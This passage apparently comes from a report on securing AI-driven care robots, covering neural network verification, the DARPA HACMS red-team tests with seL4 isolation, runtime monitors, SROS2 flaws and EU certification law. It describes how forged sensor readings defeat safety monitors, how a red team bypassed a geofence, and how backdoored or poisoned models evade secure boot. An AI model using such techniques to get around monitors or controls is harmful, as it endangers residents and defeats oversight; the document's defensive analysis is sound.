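The proof also depends on the range of *d*. If an attacker forges a reading of 3 metres while the resident is 1 metre away, the network sets a speed of 2.5 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that reading. To cover forged readings, the engineer would have to prove the limit for every distance the sensor can report. That proof would fail for this network, correctly showing that the network needs a fixed cap on its speed.

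### How large a network current tools can handle

The main public comparison of such tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for failing to decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

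The networks in the competition vary greatly in size. The table gives the number of parameters, mostly weights, in four networks that the tools try to verify. A tool may leave any problem undecided, so a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that anyone has proved the property in question.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
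| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The transformers are the most informative comparison for care robots, because vision-language-action models are usually built from the same kind of network. The winning team, which proposed the problem, cut the networks down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. These classifiers label tiny pictures correctly only about 60% of the time. Models that drive robots commonly have billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the classifiers.

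VGGNet16 makes the gap seem smaller than it is, because its problems range from changing one pixel in a picture to changing all of them, and the one-pixel version is much easier for a tool than the parameter count suggests. The problems for the small transformers also concern one picture at a time, with each colour value allowed to change by at most 1/255. A proof of this kind could rule out an attack that slightly alters one known image. It would not cover the new images that a care robot's camera produces all day, or a strange object that an attacker may put in the room.

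A method used for the taxiing controller might get around this. The controller's designers attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A tool can then check a range of positions instead of a range of pixels. For a care robot, it might check every position of a resident within two metres. But the proof would cover only scenes that the second network can generate, and those would probably not include the object an attacker would choose.

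A robot's movements also change what it sees next, so responding safely to each image on its own may not be enough. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) describes a companion competition that checks networks as part of the system they control. This is closer to what a care home needs to know, since a speed of 0.6 metres per second could be safe only if the robot stops in time.

Some tools can handle larger networks because they give only a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee could be useful evidence about accidents, but if it is based on random samples, it has the same weakness against an attacker as a long run of clean trials. A maker who wants a proof about a learned component therefore has a strong reason to keep it small, for instance by using one network to set the speed from a few distance readings and a separate one to process camera images.

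### When the model of the world is wrong

A proof about a care robot applies to a model, which may differ from the house where the robot works. The 2014 proof contained no mathematical error, but it may not hold in a real house, where visitors ring the doorbell. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) reports that most formal verification in robotics concentrated on the robot and its internal structure, which suggests that residents and visitors were often the least developed part of a model.

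Webster and colleagues accept that no model can represent every aspect of reality, so in 2015 they modelled the resident in four ways, reasoning that each gives some assurance and all four together give more. This is reasonable, but all four models are built on the assumption that the sensors are accurate, so agreement among them is not evidence of how the robot behaves when readings are false. Dixon and colleagues let the sensor readings take any value, which is a better approach where security is the concern. The drawback is that many useful properties then fail in runs that would never happen without an attacker.

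The researchers also proposed comparing the model with the house by checking whether the four properties held during the 21 recorded hours. A mismatch would show that the model needed redesigning. They planned to combine proofs with simulation and physical trials, an approach that *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) takes up.

Translating the robot into a model can also introduce errors. Dixon and colleagues translated the rules by hand, which they warn is slow and potentially error-prone. A verification tool can usually read a neural network directly, but many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that a result very close to the limit can change depending on how a computer runs the network. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the robot needs.

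The checking program could also give a wrong answer. An AI coding assistant largely wrote vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, over two months. The competition penalizes wrong answers, so vibecheck's ranking is good evidence that it rarely gives them, but a buyer who relies on a proof would be wise to ask for a second tool's result.

### When the property is wrong

A robot can fully satisfy a property and still fail the resident. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) note that a learned system may work as its makers trained it to but not as they intended. They describe a proposal from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, for a separate requirement called *intent*, which is that the behaviour engineers specify must match the behaviour people want.

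The medicine property of the Care-O-bot shows how easily the two can diverge. Webster and colleagues write that the robot will always remind the resident to take their medicine at 5 p.m. But the formula they checked establishes less than this:

□(time = 5 p.m. ⇒ ◇ robot believes medicine is due)

A "belief" here is a value stored in the robot's software. The formula doesn't require the robot to speak, and in the fridge-door model a ringing doorbell can interrupt the reminder. The formula also sets no deadline, so a robot that registered the medicine at midnight would satisfy it. Similarly, the kitchen property requires only that the robot believe it is in the kitchen, so a lost robot in the hallway that believed this would satisfy it.

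The fridge property requires the robot to speak, but it may do so anywhere in the house once it has been in the living room. A resident who is in bed or hard of hearing would not be "told" in any useful sense.

Webster and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they had taken the properties they checked from engineering requirements and expected many others to come from the people who use the robots. A nurse, for example, would probably notice at once that a reminder has to reach the right room. Counterexamples can also help, because a nurse who can't read temporal logic can still read a sequence of events and say whether it would matter. Even with both measures, nobody can prove that a list of properties includes everything a resident needs.

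A better medicine property might be that within ten minutes of 5 p.m., either the robot has given the reminder in the room where the resident is, or a nurse has received an alert. To check it, the researchers would have to add the resident's true position, a finer clock and the link to the nurse to the model. They had removed most of the short delays from the fridge-door model to keep it small, and restoring them would make the checks slower. Each addition is also another part of the house that they could model incorrectly.

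## Containing a component that cannot be trusted: the HACMS aircraft

No tool can yet prove what a large learned planner will do, but engineers can prove properties of the software around it. The American defence research agency DARPA tried this between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt parts of a small quadcopter and a full-size helicopter on verified software, and professional attackers tried to take control of both aircraft before and after the rebuild. The rebuilt aircraft ran unverified camera software on the same computer as the software that passed on flight commands. A care robot with a learned planner presents much the same problem.

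### Six weeks with the source code

According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) in *The HACMS program*, the attackers, known as the Red Team, had six weeks for each assessment and all the documentation and source code, which made it a white-box test. They could not touch the aircraft, because the programme concentrated on remote attacks, which can hit many machines at once. Everyone also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

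The Red Team broke into both of the original aircraft. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the flying. The helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, is nearly ten metres long and can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who were part of the team that rebuilt the helicopter, report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers broke into it within an hour through configuration and memory errors involving bought-in components. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

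The rebuilding took three 18-month phases. In the first, engineers gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of new code and proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into this version and failed.

In the next, much harder test, the engineers added an unverified camera program running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, to imitate the bought-in software in real products. They then gave the Red Team full administrator control of the Linux part, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The Red Team attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft kept flying normally. After six weeks, the attackers had still not reached anything outside Linux.

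In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a virus from a USB stick tried to spread from the data logger to other programs. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

### How seL4 separates programs

The barrier around Linux was seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and determines what every other program may do. A microkernel does little else, so it can be small enough to verify. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers, gives seL4's size as 10,000 lines of code.

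seL4 separates programs by means of *capabilities*. A capability refers to one object, such as a stretch of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program cannot forge one, and it refuses any request for which the program holds no capability. On the quadcopter, the Linux part could send messages to a small checking program but had no capability for the wiring to the flight computer. An intruder who controlled Linux could send the checking program nonsense, but had no means of addressing the motors.

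The developers proved that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. From this they proved that no program can exceed the authority the engineers' policy gives it, change data the policy puts off limits, or learn about another program without permission. These proofs cover the code itself and, for one type of processor, the binary instructions it runs, whereas the Care-O-bot proofs covered a hand-made model of the robot's rules.

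The proofs still rest on assumptions, including that the processor behaves as the developers modelled it. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides from the seL4 team, acknowledges that they modelled its memory hardware only abstractly. At that time they had not verified the code that starts the kernel or ruled out *timing channels*, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. A timing channel would not let a hijacked planner move an arm, but it might leak information about a resident.

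The engineers must also assign capabilities correctly. An aircraft's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake among them could open an unintended route. The developers therefore wrote a tool that generates the configuration from a description of the components and proves that the two match. They verified a model of the program that sets up this configuration, but not its code, and they argued only informally that isolating the components makes the aircraft secure.

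### What the attackers still found

Cofer and colleagues write that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The Red Team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. On one aircraft, the Red Team bypassed the geofence, a program meant to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. They could also make one of the programme's ground vehicles crash into obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could brake. Radio links had weaknesses too, since the programme had excluded many aspects of communications security from its scope. Engineers who were not experts in the verification tools sometimes overestimated the guarantees they had.

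The two accounts are partly compatible. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team as finding no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. Draper Laboratory attributes the geofence and braking failures to specifications that did not match what people wanted, so the code may have met its specification. But a geofence failure could still endanger people outside the geofence, so "no exploitable vulnerabilities" is too strong a summary.

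### From a camera program to a planner

The engineers could limit what the camera program reached without understanding it. They had not verified the program, and the Red Team could replace it with any code they wanted, but the isolation still held. A maker could isolate a vision-language-action model in the same way, because a capability works the same way whether or not anyone can read the program that holds it. The model would receive camera images and send movement requests, with no access to the network, the update system or the stored passwords. A backdoor in the model could then not send bedroom video to a stranger by itself. Disconnecting the whole robot from the network would also prevent this, but isolating the model inside the robot lets the program that calls the nurse stay online.

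However, a care robot does nothing useful without its planner, whereas a helicopter can fly without its camera program. The planner must be able to move the robot, so isolation can ensure only that the planner's requests pass through a point where another program can check them.

### Checking each command

That program is a runtime monitor. The monitor alone would hold the capability for the motor controllers, so every request from the planner would have to go through it. It would compare each request with fixed limits on speed, force and distance from people, and pass on those within the limits. Otherwise, a simple controller would take over and bring the robot to a safe state. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture. The geofence added in the last phase of HACMS was a monitor of this general kind, with seL4 protecting it from tampering.

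A rule for distance could be that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest person:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m* ≤ *d*

Here *v* is the requested speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the deceleration, *m* a safety margin and *d* the measured distance to the person. Suppose the delay is 0.2 seconds, the deceleration 0.5 metres per second squared and the margin 0.3 metres. If a resident is 1 metre away and the requested speed is 0.6 metres per second, the robot needs 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.3 = 0.78 metres, so the monitor allows the request. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 1.5 metres, so the monitor blocks the request.

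The table gives the fastest speed the rule permits at several distances. The last column shows how far the robot would travel before stopping if its brakes were half as strong as the maker assumed, perhaps because of a heavy load or a wet floor.

| Measured distance (m) | Fastest permitted speed (m/s) | Expected stopping distance (m) | Stopping distance with half the braking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
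| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

In all but the first row, the robot would hit the resident even though the monitor applied its rule correctly. This is the sort of mistake that let the Red Team crash the ground vehicle. The rule also treats the resident as standing still. A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to stop, and in that time a resident walking towards it at 0.5 metres per second covers 0.7 metres, more than twice the margin. A maker therefore has to measure the braking under bad conditions and choose a margin that allows for people's movements.

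The simple controller needs as much care as the rule. Stopping is usually right for a robot on wheels, but a lifting robot that stopped would leave a resident hanging in the air, so its controller should lower the resident slowly. The controller and the rule can both be short and readable, which makes them much better candidates for proof than the planner.

### Where a monitor fails

Forged distance readings defeat a monitor as they defeated the small speed-setting network. With a false reading of 3 metres, the rule permits a speed from which the robot needs 2.7 metres to stop, even if the resident is 1 metre away. DARPA's programme description, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, warns that attacks on such machines can cause physical damage "while hiding the effects from monitors". To make forgery harder, the maker can give the monitor its own distance sensor, on wiring that no other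 program can write to. A fixed top speed and a bumper that cuts the power would limit the damage if that sensor also failed.

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that suggests how much an independent sensor can help. Three small wheeled robots ran under a central controller, and the researchers used one of them to send false positions for another. The controller then planned a bad route for the victim, which drove into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was switched off. With obstacle avoidance on, the victim stopped because its orders conflicted with what it sensed. Stopping prevented a collision but also interrupted the robot's work, which would matter little for a robot carrying laundry but a lot for one on its way to a resident who has fallen.

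A genuine command can also be dangerous. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order a military aircraft to do anything, including crash, and they saw no straightforward defence if an attacker stole that user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS software would therefore accept a well-formed message that harms the aircraft. It presents runtime monitoring as a partial remedy, but also describes an attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and monitoring used alone. Care homes are better placed than armies to limit harmful commands, because no relative ever needs to drive a robot into a resident. The monitor can therefore apply its limits to everyone, including a thief using a relative's phone.

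Limits on movement also fail to prevent harm from permitted actions, such as delivering the wrong tablets. A hijacked companion robot could tell a resident, in its usual voice, that the doctor has cancelled her heart tablets. A telepresence robot could drive slowly to the bathroom door and block it. The maker could let only a small, ordinary program make statements about medicines, reading them from the care record, but a robot that converses freely could still mislead someone in many other ways.

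When the robot fails to raise an alarm, the monitor has no command to check. A regular signal to the nurses' station would reveal a robot that had been silenced, but not one that kept sending the signal while ignoring a resident on the floor. To catch that second failure, the home needs a fall sensor whose alarm does not pass through the planner.

### The cost, and who has adopted it

The seL4 team estimated that they spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and nine more improving their tools. A robot maker does not have to repeat this work, because the kernel is free and open-source. Its speed should not be an obstacle either, since a standard message between programs took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel.

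The maker itself has to pay for dividing up its existing software. Boeing's engineers, who did most of this work themselves, began with a mission computer running 87,000 lines of code. They first put all of it in a single compartment on top of seL4, which by itself added no security. They then split it into several compartments with narrow connections, and finally rewrote the most critical ones as small separate programs. The developers of seL4 claim that systems built this way can cost less than traditional testing. That may be true for makers of military aircraft, who already spend heavily on assurance, but a small company selling companion robots would be spending much less on it to begin with.

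A proof also applies only to particular hardware. In 2018, seL4 ran on seven types of processor, but the full chain of proofs was current for just one. A buyer told that a robot "uses seL4" should therefore ask which version and processor the proofs cover.

Adoption since the programme ended has been uneven. Its researchers studied how to apply the tools to small military ground robots, transport vehicles and satellites, and DARPA says that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted them. But *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* reports that the quadcopter's verified autopilot has not been widely adopted. The test results also come from vehicles, whose planners did not have to handle contact with people. They are strong evidence that isolation can work, but weak evidence about how well a monitor would protect a resident whom a robot is feeding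 or lifting.

### Security in ROS 2

Many robots instead use the Robot Operating System, now in its second version, ROS 2. Despite its name, it is a set of software libraries that usually runs on Linux. It divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. A camera node might publish pictures on one topic, and a planner might read them and publish movement commands on another. ROS 2 does not encrypt these messages by default.

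SROS2, an optional extension to ROS 2, adds encryption, a certificate that proves each node's identity, and a signed file that lists the topics the node may use. The file resembles a set of capabilities, but seL4 keeps every capability out of the program's reach, whereas the ROS 2 permission file is stored on the robot it is supposed to restrict.

Deng and colleagues examined whether SROS2 enforces its own rules. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, far too many to model in full, so they reduced the communication software to 23 key functions. They wrote six requirements, such as that a node's actual permissions always match those the system's owner set, and used model checking to look for violations. They assumed that the attacker controlled one robot in a fleet that otherwise had SROS2 correctly switched on.

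They found four weaknesses. Two allowed a robot to keep permissions after the owner had withdrawn them. The other two leaked information, one through a default setting that left message details unencrypted and the other through permission files in official example projects that revealed too much about other nodes. In a simulated clinic, the attacker recorded where the other robots were and worked out that one was patrolling between nurses' rooms and another was guiding people from the counter to the waiting area.

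The method reports only genuine violations, but it can miss some. Deng and colleagues noticed another leak themselves, outside their model, in which the pattern of encrypted traffic suggests which nodes are receiving a message.

The repair was partial. According to *Secure SROS2*, the project's website, the maintainers of ROS 2 added the suggested remedy, certificate revocation, to the development version in July 2022. According to the paper, they had added instructions for revoking certificates by hand, and a complete automatic solution did not yet exist. Deng and colleagues also built their own defence, which encrypts each message for its intended recipients, so that a robot with outdated permissions cannot read it. This defence stopped the attacks they had demonstrated, but it cannot prevent a hostile robot from flooding the network with messages.

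For most makers, a more basic problem is switching the protection on and setting it up correctly. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the extension's tools, acknowledges that securing ROS had remained prone to human error, for instance when engineers distribute the permission files. In December 2022, SwRI, a research institute in Texas, began adapting ROS 2 software to the extension after finding many of the usual tools difficult to use with security enabled. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on four-legged robots, reports that security is only partly configured in many ROS 2 systems whose developers believe they are using it. A maker's statement that a robot "supports" ROS 2 security therefore does not show that the robot is protected. An assessor can get better evidence by sending the robot a movement command from a node without permission and checking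 that the motors do not respond.

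## Certifying a care robot under European law

Most care homes could not send a robot a forged command to see whether its motors respond, so they rely on someone else to have examined the robot before it went on sale. European Union law determines who must examine it and what they must check.

Suppose a small company plans to launch a home assistant in March 2028 and sell it to families and care homes. The assistant is a waist-high robot on wheels, with cameras, a laser scanner and a screen but no arms. A neural network trained on camera images steers it from room to room. It talks through a language model that another company supplies and runs on a server. It reminds people of appointments, connects video calls and alerts a relative if it finds somebody on the floor.

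Before launching a care robot, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law. Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* how this works for machines. The law sets broad requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose (a *harmonised standard*), the product is presumed to comply. Makers assess many products themselves, but for riskier ones they need a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a government has approved. The product carries the CE mark in either case, so a buyer can't tell from the mark alone whether anyone outside the company has examined the robot.

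### Medical device or household helper

The company has to decide early what it will claim the robot is for. The Medical Device Regulation covers products whose makers intend them for a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The maker's statements, including its advertising, determine the intended purpose. A robot that keeps someone company and reminds her of appointments has no medical purpose, but it becomes a medical device if the maker advertises that it can also detect early Parkinson's disease from the way she walks.

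Other care robots can qualify as medical devices more directly, such as a feeding arm that its maker sells to people who can't use their hands. Fall alarms are borderline, because detecting that someone is on the floor is arguably not a medical purpose, whereas predicting falls in patients with a neurological disease probably is.

The maker of a device in the lowest risk class usually assesses the device's compliance itself. Software that informs a diagnosis belongs to at least the next class up, so for the Parkinson's version, a notified body would have to examine the technical file and audit the company's quality system. The file must contain a risk analysis and a clinical evaluation, which assesses the medical evidence.

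The security requirements take up only a few lines of this long regulation. The maker has to manage information security while developing the software, state the minimum security measures needed in the device's operating environment, and protect the device against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. None of these requirements deals specifically with learned models. The regulation also requires software to perform reliably and repeatably, and a notified body could use this requirement to demand tests of the learned navigation. But reliable performance in ordinary use is weak evidence against a backdoor, as the calculation for 3,000 clean trials showed.

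The company decides to drop the Parkinson's claim. This spares it the clinical evaluation, and it also changes which of the other laws apply.

### When a hacked robot is an unsafe machine

If a care robot has no medical purpose, its main safety law will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation.

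The word "robot" never appears in the regulation. It defines machinery roughly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system, so Mahler concludes that robots are included unless an exclusion applies. One exclusion that could apply covers household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum would probably be excluded. A companion robot that follows a resident around is harder to classify, but this company also sells to care homes, so it treats its robot as machinery.

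A robot that falls under the exclusion still has to meet the Radio Equipment Directive. Since August 2025, the directive's security rules have required internet-connected radio products to protect networks, personal data and payments, but they do not cover an attacker driving the robot into someone.

The Machinery Regulation sets cybersecurity requirements for care robots. Its heading "protection against corruption" requires that connecting the robot to another device, whether in the room or over the internet, does not lead to a dangerous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. The robot must also collect evidence of any interference with its software and keep a log of safety software versions for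 five years after each upload.

#### When an outsider has to look

The company normally assesses all this itself, but it needs a notified body if a safety function depends on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning. The notified body might then examine the design and a sample robot, or the company's whole quality system. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists both procedures among the regulation's assessment procedures.

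The company can therefore choose between two designs that lead to different assessments. In the first, the neural network steers, but a short conventional program connected to the laser scanner stops the wheels when anything comes too close. The learned system performs no safety function, so the company can assess the robot without a notified body. In the second, the network also decides whether the shape ahead is a person and whether to brake. A safety function then depends on machine learning, so a notified body may have to examine the robot.

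The first design is cheaper to certify. It is also better, because the scanner program acts as a simple runtime monitor. The rule thus rewards makers for keeping safety functions out of the opaque component. The rule would be stronger if someone outside the company had to examine the monitor. A scanner bought as a separate safety component comes with its own conformity assessment, but its maker can often do that assessment alone by following harmonised standards.

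The word "self-evolving" is seriously ambiguous. Mahler notes that the regulation doesn't define how the behaviour evolves, though he thinks it reasonable to infer that machine learning could be the means. Many makers train a network and fix its weights before selling it, and a company could argue that such a network does not evolve at all. On that reading, only a network that went on learning would need outside examination, so a fixed network that decides when to brake could enter people's homes without any. This would be hard to reconcile with the regulation's preamble, which gives opacity as one reason for the stricter rules, because fixing a network's weights doesn't make it easier to understand. A cautious company would consult a notified body even if its network's weights were fixed.

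For self-evolving systems, the regulation deals with opacity mainly by limiting what the robot can do. The robot must not go beyond its defined "task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it. It must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. The regulation doesn't require anyone to explain why the network made a decision. Since nobody can yet do this reliably, limits and records seem a sensible substitute. The limits are hard to set in advance, though, because the maker can't know the layout of every bedroom and, as Mahler points out, the owner often decides where a robot goes and what it does there.

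The regulation lets national authorities demand the source code of safety-related programs if they give a reason and need the code to check compliance, but care homes have no such right.

Some safety requirements create new work for the security engineer. An autonomous mobile robot needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe place. An intruder could misuse this function, so the company has to include it in the analysis of corruption.

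### EN 50742 and ISO 13482

The planned European standard EN 50742 is meant to set out what "protection against corruption" means in practice. It was still in its final vote at the start of October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide from IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking.

Under the standard, the company first lists what an attacker would have to alter to defeat a safety function, such as the scanner's stop signal, the speed limit or the update channel. It then estimates how exposed each item is, and how capable an attacker might be and how much time they would have. Finally, it combines these estimates with the severity of the possible injury to set a level from 0, for equipment on a completely isolated network, to 3, for a highly probable or almost certain attack. Higher levels call for stronger protection. The home assistant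 is always online and often unobserved at night, so the company could hardly justify a level of 0.

The protective measures include authentication for anyone who changes safety settings, checks that commands come from a genuine source, and *secure boot*, which lets the robot start only software that its maker has signed. The maker also has to document the logs well enough for other people to read them. This would help a care home that suspected an intrusion and didn't want to depend on the maker's account.

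Secure boot would stop an intruder from replacing the navigation network after delivery. It would not help if the network had a backdoor from the start, because the company would sign the weights without knowing about the backdoor and the robot would accept them. It also would not stop an attack that places a misleading object in front of the camera.

Privacy is also mostly outside the standard. DIN's *Safety of Machinery*, a project notice from the German standards body, limits the scope to corruption "resulting in hazardous situations". CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), from the European committee responsible for the standard, adds that its subject can overlap with cybersecurity but is not identical to it. A stranger who copies bedroom video without affecting the robot's movements has probably not created a hazard in this sense. The draft's worked examples are a packaging machine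 and a radio-controlled loading crane, so a maker of care robots will have to decide for itself how to rate an attack that endangers someone who can't move out of the way.

ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, but its current edition, from 2014, has no separate clause on cybersecurity. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. A draft that ISO circulated in 2024 has a clause on "cyber security and data privacy", with parts on data security, access privileges and stable operation. The clause takes up less than two of the draft's 124 pages, so it can't contain much detail. The draft also has a clause on autonomous decisions.

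The new edition excludes medical robots, and CEN's *Robotics* (2026), the European version of the draft, sets no requirements for robots that transport people. A separate ISO working draft on safety rules common to industrial and service robots excludes lifting people. A company that builds a lifting robot will therefore find little in these documents about the robot's most dangerous function and may have to rely on medical standards instead.

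### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software and a data connection. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, three months before the company's launch. If the company had kept the Parkinson's claim, the act would not apply, because it excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation.

The company must assess the robot's security risks and sell it with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, with secure default settings and with a way to install security updates. It must list the product's software components in a *software bill of materials* and check the components it buys. It must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. These duties extend to servers that the company provides and the robot needs to perform one of its functions. A server flaw like the Romo vacuum's would therefore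 count as a flaw in the product.

The act's reporting rules have been in force since 11 September 2026. Makers must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and they must also inform the affected users. The rules also apply to products that went on sale before that date, so they cover non-medical care robots in use today.

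The duty applies only to flaws that attackers are exploiting, which limits what care homes will hear. Researchers found the flaws in temi, and nobody reported an attack that used them, so the same discovery today would probably not trigger the duty. From December 2027, a maker must also publish information about vulnerabilities, but only once it has repaired them. Care homes would then learn of flaws like temi's from the maker.

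#### Who may assess the robot

Under the act, most makers may assess their own products. Stricter rules apply to "important" products, which include smart home virtual assistants, security cameras and baby monitors. Makers of these may still assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards, but otherwise need an outside assessor. A few categories, such as firewalls, always need outside assessment.

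The product's core function determines its category. The company could argue that its robot is mainly a mobile companion and that the voice assistant is secondary, which would keep it off the list. A regulator could reply that most customers will spend their time talking to the robot, and that it controls their lights. I think the company's lawyers would concede that the regulator had a fair case, but if the company lost, it would only have to follow a standard or hire an assessor.

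The act mainly addresses opacity that comes from closed components. The bill of materials will name the language model's software and the operating system, so the company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its robot. The company does not have to publish the list, though authorities can ask for it. The list does not show what a network has learned, and a backdoored model would appear under the same name as a clean one.

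#### Two security standards

ETSI EN 303 645 is a baseline security standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet. It bans universal default passwords, requires a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and covers updates, secure communication and the deletion of personal data. It also forbids hard-coded secrets like those McAfee found in temi. However, it was written for consumer devices in general, and it covers how a device communicates with the maker's online services but not the services themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act covers those services better.

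IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, with separate parts for how a maker develops its products, for whole systems and for individual components (part 4-2). Its security levels are defined by the type of threat. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills, and levels 3 and 4 assume attackers with specialist knowledge and more resources. EN 50742 accepts the IEC 62443 standards as an alternative to its own method. This suits large manufacturers that already use them, but EN 50742's own method is probably easier for the small company.

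### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Of the four laws, only the AI Act has requirements that name the attacks learned models are prone to. Makers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The transparency duty is weaker than it sounds, because a user can understand one output without being able to predict the next.

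An AI system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product. The law does not require one for the home assistant with the separate scanner program, so its navigation network is not high-risk.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the company added a feature that judged from a resident's face whether she was sad, the earlier date could apply.

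Under the amendments, the act's high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt regulated products in general, arguing that existing laws already covered them. The final text kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. For machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act* that has to apply by 2 August 2028.

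Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years, and that technical standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The objection about standards is right, but the two-year gap is less damaging than it appears, because AI in other regulated products won't face the high-risk duties before August 2028 either. The gap becomes a real disadvantage for machinery if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules. In the meantime, EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full.

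Another provision, which could matter more for care homes, lets a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the company had kept the Parkinson's claim and launched in March 2028, it could have sold that robot for years without the protection against poisoned data that the AI Act requires. A significant design change would end the exemption, so a company might hesitate to replace an old network with a safer one.

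Lighter rules apply to the language model. The robot must make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system, and the supplier must give the company information about the model's capabilities and limits. But if the robot has no medical purpose, none of the four laws requires an outsider to test in advance whether the model might mislead a resident about her medicines.

### Were safety and security still apart?

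In 2021, the legal scholars Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and Tobias Mahler used the example of care robots to argue that European law was poorly prepared for machines that are both physical and connected. Separate rules governed product safety and cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 had created a framework for security certificates, but no law required a robot's maker to obtain one. Fosch-Villaronga and Mahler wanted policymakers to treat cybersecurity as an inseparable part of safety.

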